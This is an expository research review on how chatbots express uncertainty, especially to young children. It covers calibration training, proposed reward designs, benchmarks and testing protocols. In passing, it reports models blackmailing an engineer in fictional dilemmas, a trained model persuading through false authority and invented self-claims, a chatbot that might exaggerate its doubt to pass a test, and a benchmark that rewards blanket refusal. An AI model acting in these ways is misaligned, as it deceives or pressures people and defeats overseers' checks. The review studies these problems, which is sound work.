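The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer replies with better outcomes. To test it, they showed five adults answers to 100 questions, excluding questions whose answers the adults already knew. The adults accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, a drop of 47%. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. This is encouraging, though a test with five people is very small.

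The trained model also began to abstain from answering some questions, although none of its training examples contained an abstention. In tests with the simulated listener, the share of questions it didn't answer rose from about 1% to 25%, and the increase was mostly in questions the original model tended to get wrong.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to whole paragraphs. They call a model calibrated *for a particular reader* if that reader can use its text to make well-calibrated predictions. They had a model write many paragraphs about a topic and another summarise them, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. Training on these summaries taught the model to use phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of..." and "I am certain that..."

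The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a simulated reader read each of the model's paragraphs and gave probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The model received a larger reward when the reader gave the right answer a higher probability. After this training, human readers made better-calibrated predictions from its paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be accurate, with no loss of accuracy. The benefit extended to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write.

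Band and colleagues justify using a simulated reader partly by arguing that reading isn't fundamentally hard. If a paragraph lists the possible answers with percentages, the reader only has to find them, but for a five-year-old the hard part would be interpreting the percentages.

### A proposal for a child listener

Because Band and colleagues define calibration for a particular reader, a developer could in principle replace their reader with a child. This is only a proposal, and none of the researchers above tested it. It would take four steps:

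1. Researchers give children of different ages answers that differ only in how much they hedge, and record what each child does. The child might feed a toy hamster, ask a parent or look for another answer.
2. They build a simulated child that predicts these actions and how sure a child would be.
3. Developers train the chatbot using the simulated child's reactions.
4. They test the chatbot on new children.

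Let $b$ be how strongly the child ends up believing the answer, and $a$ again be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rewarding only a small difference between them could teach the chatbot to exaggerate its doubt, so the reward also needs a term for honesty. If $m$ is how sure the words would sound to an adult who understands hedges, and $c$ is the chatbot's own confidence, the reward could be

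$$R = -(b-a)^2 - \lambda\,(m-c)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much honesty counts. Eikema and colleagues' method could supply $c$, and Tao and colleagues' program could supply $m$. A company that wants an absolute ban on misstating confidence could discard dishonest replies instead of penalising them. The squared error suits children better than the logarithm that Band and colleagues used, because one child who was completely sure of a falsehood would make a logarithmic penalty infinite.

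Now suppose that the child becomes 90% sure after any answer. Then $b$ is 0.9 whether the chatbot says "yes", "I think so" or "maybe", and the first term can't favour one wording over another. Here are the expected errors for a chatbot that is 60% sure, with a child who starts at 50%:

| What the chatbot does | Child's expected error |
|---|---|
| Says "Yes" | 0.33 |
| Says "I think so" | 0.33 |
| Declines to answer | 0.25 |
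| Sends the child to a grown-up, whom the child asks half the time | 0.15 |
| Looks it up, becomes 90% sure, then answers | 0.09 |

Declining to answer this child, referring them to someone else and answering more accurately all help, but rewording the answer does not. The conduct view of honesty recommends these three measures, and a model would learn them through training without an explicit rule.

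The same thing would happen with Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' ranking. If a listener accepts everything, the only outcomes are accepted right answers and accepted wrong ones, so the method would teach the model only to be right. The researchers tested training for correctness alone as a comparison. With one of their models, right answers then sounded surer to the simulated listener than wrong ones 58% of the time, compared with 74% after the full method. To teach abstention to a model whose listener accepts everything, developers would have to include abstentions among the training examples and rank them between right and wrong answers.

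The honesty term keeps the chatbot's hedges accurate. If the reward had only the first term, the hedges could disappear without affecting the child, but a parent listening nearby would lose useful information. Band and colleagues also penalised their model for moving too far from its starting point, so a developer could first train a chatbot to hedge faithfully and then use this penalty to preserve the habit.

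Real children probably pay some attention to hedges. The four-year-olds in Bridgers and colleagues' experiment were less likely to follow a woman's advice if she said she was guessing. So training with a realistic simulated child might improve the model's wording a little, and more for older children. But a simulation is most likely to be wrong about small differences like these.

### Simulated children and persuasive models

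The easiest way to simulate a child is to tell a language model to act like a five-year-old, but the result would probably reflect how adults write about five-year-olds. Simulations of adults can also be inaccurate. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' simulated listener accepted clearly fewer right answers after training, but the human listeners accepted almost as many as before. A similar error in a simulated child could teach a chatbot to withhold answers that real children would have used well.

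Training with one simulated average child can also be misleading. Suppose that "I think so" leaves half of children 95% sure and the other half 45% sure. The average child would be 70% sure, which looks perfect for a chatbot that is also 70% sure, and would have an expected error of 0.21. But the real children's average error is 0.27, and none of them has the right level of confidence. Training with many different simulated children would reveal this.

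A more serious risk is that the model learns to persuade. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues reward right answers only if the listener accepts them, so a model benefits from sounding authoritative when it is right. Their trained model gave more detailed answers and sometimes stressed how obvious they were. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered correctly, gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh," which might discourage a child who had asked in earnest from asking again.

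The ranking also checks only the final answer, so it does not penalise an invented detail beside a right answer. The untrained model already invented such details, claiming to remember reading about Pearl Harbor in school. With a simulated child as the listener, training might favour claims such as "I'm your friend and I know lots about animals." Children in Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's studies were more eager to learn from robots with human-like abilities, even when those abilities were irrelevant. Developers could check every claim in a reply, including those about the chatbot itself, and reject the reply if any are false. They could also check whether children have become more willing to believe the chatbot when it is wrong.

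### How far trained habits spread

When adults and children use the same model, habits it learns for one group can affect its answers to the other. An adult might start getting "ask someone you trust" instead of a hedged answer. To guard against this, developers can train the model on pairs of conversations in which a child and an adult ask the same question and get suitably different replies. They can also keep the children's training in a separate add-on and load it only in the children's product. Rewriting answers afterwards, as Yeh and colleagues do, also leaves the original model unchanged. But neither the add-on nor the rewriting step helps a child using the adult product.

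Training can also generalise too little. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found this when trying to stop its models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

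The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. By contrast, training on situations close to the test improved test scores without reducing bad behaviour in separate audits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

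These findings concern ethical conduct, and nobody has shown that they apply to hedging. If they do, a model trained on a thousand examples of children asking about pet food might still tell a child "I think so" about a berry. Examples might work better if they include the reason, such as "You can't check this yourself and a mistake could hurt him, so ask a grown-up first." That reason also applies to berries and medicines but not to adults who can check, so it might also help keep the model from answering those adults the same way.

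Developers could also train the model on a version of the advice conversations. A babysitter might write, "He's four and wants to know if he can eat these berries. I'm pretty sure they're blackberries. What do I tell him?" The model would explain why "pretty sure" won't protect a four-year-old and suggest keeping the berries out of reach until someone who knows has looked at them. To find out whether the lesson carries over to other subjects, the developers would have to leave some, such as medicines, out of the training and test the model on those.

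## Tests of whether a model's honesty works for these users

A company can test whether a model sounds as sure as its accuracy warrants. It can also test how strongly people believe each answer after hearing it. Nearly all published tests are of the first kind, and a model can do well on them while leaving a five-year-old certain of things that are false.

### Measuring the words

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines epistemic honesty as claiming no more than one's evidence justifies and distinguishes it from accuracy. A model that states its guesses as facts may often be right and still be dishonest in this sense.

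The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To apply it to hedges, testers need a number for each phrase, which they can get by asking people how sure it sounds. Suppose a chatbot answers 200 yes-or-no questions about animals:

| Wording | Answers | Right | How sure it sounds to adults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 100 | 95 (95%) | 95% | 0 points |
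| "Probably" | 60 | 45 (75%) | 70% | 5 points |
| "I'm not sure, but maybe" | 40 | 16 (40%) | 50% | 10 points |

Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives

$$\frac{100 \times 0 + 60 \times 5 + 40 \times 10}{200} = 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

A good overall score can hide errors that cancel out. A model's 60 "probably" answers might include 30 about dinosaurs, of which 27 are right, and 30 about pet food, of which 18 are right. "Probably" would then be too weak for dinosaurs and too strong for pet food, where a mistake matters more. Testers should calculate the error separately for each subject.

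### How models use and interpret hedges

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, nine models read 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. Calibration scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were higher when models used stronger phrases for higher numbers. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrases for the same estimates, and it scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on certainty. No model scored above 0.40 on certainty, and most defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain".

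Those low scores may make the models look worse than they are. Even in the least certain forecasts, the estimates were typically within about 7 points of their average, so a person might reasonably have called every forecast fairly certain. When the researchers measured certainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give 11 expressions of probability a number from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They also agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give the other expressions higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If a model uses "possible" for a 51% chance, a typical reader will think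 the chance is lower.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* found the opposite. All nine models tended to choose phrases that overstated how likely an event was, compared with ranges set by experts, although GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point. The results may differ because this study had models choose phrases, while the other had them interpret phrases. Users see the phrases a model chooses, so a company should test those.

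Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model interprets hedges the same way it uses them. They gave a model a number, asked for a phrase to express it, and later asked the same model what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than the 25-point error it would get by answering 50 every time. A toy company that picks a small model to save money may therefore get one whose hedges convey very little.

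In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions using hedges, then fitted a number to each phrase according to how well it predicted correct answers. On science questions, the fitted value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 in ratings by people. The fitted value may not be reliable. "Likely" got exactly zero and two other phrases also got 0.355, which suggests that some of the values are based on few answers.

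The same study has a firmer result on school maths problems. When Duan and colleagues interpreted GPT-4o's hedges as people do, a right answer sounded surer than a wrong one only about 41% of the time, worse than chance. Using the fitted numbers raised this to about 60%. A program can look up those numbers, but a user has only the ordinary meanings of the words.

The confidence behind a phrase also changes with the subject. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* reports how well a model's average confidence when using a phrase on one set of questions predicted its confidence when it used the phrase again. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 points on similar questions and 26 points on other sets. A parent who has learned how much to trust the chatbot's "probably" about dinosaurs may therefore misjudge it about medicines.

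Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested the calibration of 23 versions of open models in seven languages, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. Calibration was best in English, though its lead over French could be due to chance. The models were better calibrated when they hedged in words than when they stated a percentage.

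Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence each hedge could convey. The average range was 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Part of this difference may come from the hedges themselves, which a language model had written separately in each language. Only seven to ten people rated the hedges in each language.

The researchers excluded raters whose answers were far from a phrase's intended meaning, such as a maximum above 60% for a phrase meant to sound very unsure. This filter, like Tao and colleagues', would exclude a child who hears "maybe" as "yes", so a test for children would need another way to catch careless answers.

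### What child-safety benchmarks score

MinorBench, Safe-Child-LLM and SproutBench are sets of test questions that check whether models are safe for children. None of them scores whether a model is honest about its uncertainty.

Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025), in *MinorBench*, asked six models 299 unsafe or inappropriate questions and counted refusals, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the questions when told only that it was a teaching assistant for children, and 97.0% when told to help 12-year-olds with maths and answer nothing irrelevant.

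*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 prompts and rates the responses on a scale from firm refusal, through evasion, to encouraging the harm. The scale counts giving users what they ask for as a failure. That makes sense for a question about stealing from a parent, but the scale can't assess an answer about whether hamsters can eat grapes.

*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on 1,283 prompts written for ages up to 18. It scored six qualities, including safety, emotional support and educational value, but did not score factual accuracy or the expression of doubt. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, came first with an average of 4.61 out of 5. Parents can't infer from such a score that the model gets its facts right.

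In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) came closer to what is needed by varying who seemed to be asking. They gave 13 models 500 questions in three forms: with no sign of a child, with details that suggested a child, and with an instruction that the user was aged 7 to 11. Stating the age raised every model's average score above 3.8 out of 5, and the best reached 4.98. But none of their six scores covers uncertainty either.

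In the same study, the share of replies with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6% when details in the question suggested that the user was a child. Another language model graded the replies and may have counted some simplifications as errors, and the added details also changed the questions slightly. Still, companies should check whether their models become less accurate when they simplify answers.

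Arif and colleagues also examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming the child. About a quarter simply recommended a parent or family member, and fewer than a third named an adult who wasn't involved. A test that gives credit for every "ask a grown-up" would also credit replies that might send the child to the person harming them.

KORA, a child-safety project, measures what it calls epistemic humility, which *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) defines as how often a model admits uncertainty or encourages the child to check. Differences in humility accounted for 31% of the variation in the models' overall safety scores, compared with 77% for differences in how often they suggested involving a trusted adult.

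Herlin's measure counts how often a model expresses doubt, not whether the doubt was justified, so a model that said "I'm not sure" before every correct answer would look very humble. KORA also lists false information presented as fact among its risks, which should catch confident errors but not cases where a child takes a hedged guess as certain. KORA's *Risk taxonomy* starts at age seven, so it leaves out younger children, who have the most trouble with hedges.

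### A protocol for testing the listener

A company could test what listeners believe in six steps:

1. Collect yes-or-no questions with known answers that children can't check for themselves. Put each one to the model many times, with no sign of who is asking, and group the questions by how often the model is right. Match the groups by subject, so that the hard questions aren't all about medicine and the easy ones all about pets.
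2. Ask the model the same questions as a five-year-old, a nine-year-old, an adult, and an adult who finds English difficult. Keep the wording of the question identical and give the clue separately, as in "I'm 5."
3. Have two people list the factual claims in each reply without knowing which user received it. A reply to a child can be shorter, or refer the child to an adult, but it fails if it contradicts the adult version or drops a warning.
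4. Ask real listeners from each group what they already think, then play them the replies meant for their group. Measure what they believe, what they do, and whether they ask anyone else. Give some listeners no reply, for comparison.
5. Score overtrust and undertrust separately.
6. Tell the listeners the right answers at the end of the session. Correcting each answer immediately would change how much they trust the next one.

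Few five-year-olds can give a percentage, but they could divide ten tokens between a "yes" box and a "no" box. Nine tokens in "yes" would count as 90% sure. The children would need practice first, such as guessing the colour of a marble drawn from a bag whose contents they have seen. Researchers should report the results of children who struggle with the practice separately instead of leaving them out.

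Researchers could measure reliance by giving the child a toy hamster and a plate of pretend food, then recording whether the child feeds the hamster, chooses something else, or waits. An adult should sit nearby, busy with something, and answer only if asked. Vanderbilt and colleagues found that children accepted an inaccurate informant's answer when a better informant was present but volunteered nothing, so an adult who offered help would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

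Let $b$ be a child's belief in an answer and $p$ the share of answers with that wording that are right. The two scores are averages over all children and answers:

$$\text{overtrust} = \text{average of } \max(b-p,\,0), \qquad \text{undertrust} = \text{average of } \max(p-b,\,0).$$

Scoring each child separately keeps one who is too sure of the chatbot's answers from cancelling out one who is too doubtful. When the chatbot declines to answer, testers can't measure trust in its answer, so they should record how often children then ask someone else and how many right answers the chatbot withheld.

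### Simulated children, parents and real children

Testing with simulated children is the cheapest option and exposes nobody to falsehoods. KORA's *Overview* describes tests of consumer apps in which one language model plays a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17 and another scores the conversation. Common Sense Media also imitates young users, with prompts based on topics that young users raise. These simulations work well for finding bad replies, including ones that appear only after several questions. In Arif and colleagues' simulated conversations, the quality of replies fell by as much as 0.96 points on the five-point scale.

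Results from tests with simulated children may not hold for real ones. KORA's *we evaluated the ai apps kids use* notes that the simulated child may not talk the way children do, and that short conversations miss the effects of weeks of use. A simulated child also has no beliefs to measure, so researchers can rely on its answers only after comparing them with what real children do.

Parents' ratings cost more than simulations but much less than laboratory sessions, and they carry little ethical risk. Parents know whether their child tends to ask before acting. But they hear hedges as adults do, so a parent may approve of "I think so, but I'm not certain" because it sounds responsible. It is better to ask parents to predict what their child would do, with questions like "Would your daughter feed the hamster after hearing this?" Researchers could check these predictions against what the children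 do. If the predictions are accurate, later tests could use parents alone.

Only studies with real children can show directly what children believe, but these studies are slow and expensive. With 100 children in an age group, chance alone can shift a result near 50% by about 10 points either way. A study of four age groups at that precision needs about 400 children, plus staff to run every session. A child who has taken part will also know some of the answers, so testing each new version of the chatbot requires new children or new questions.

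Tests with children also face tighter ethical limits. Parents have to give permission, and the child has to agree and be free to stop. No researcher should let a child act on a wrong answer about real medicine, so the test uses a toy hamster. The results may not fully apply to the questions where mistakes do the most harm.

Adults with dementia need extra protection in tests that use false answers, because they may forget the correction and keep believing the false answer. Researchers could instead play them only true answers, some hedged and some plain, and see whether the hedges change what they do. This would avoid the risk of leaving them misinformed.

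A company could test thousands of replies on simulated children, fix the obvious failures, and run sessions with real children only for versions it might release.

### A model that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a company allows its chatbot up to 5 points of calibration error and up to 10 points each of overtrust and undertrust. The chatbot that answered 200 questions about animals passes the test of its words, with an error of 3.5 points. It also gives five-year-olds the same facts and hedges as adults, so it passes the content check. The company then plays the answers to a group of five-year-olds, who all react alike:

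| Wording | Right | How sure the children are | Overtrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| "Probably" | 75% | 92% | 17 points |
| "I'm not sure, but maybe" | 40% | 90% | 50 points |

These beliefs are invented, but they describe children who barely notice hedges. Their overtrust is

$$\frac{100 \times 0 + 60 \times 17 + 40 \times 50}{200} = 15.1 \text{ points},$$

so the chatbot fails. Of its 44 wrong answers, 39 came with a hedge that would have warned an adult.

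The company could replace the 40 least certain answers with "I'm not sure enough to say. Ask a grown-up." Overtrust on the other 160 answers would then be about 6.4 points, which passes. The children would avoid 24 wrong answers and lose 16 right ones, though a grown-up might supply some of those.

The company could also try to pass by having the chatbot exaggerate its doubt to children. The calibration test would catch this only if the company ran it on replies to children as well as adults.
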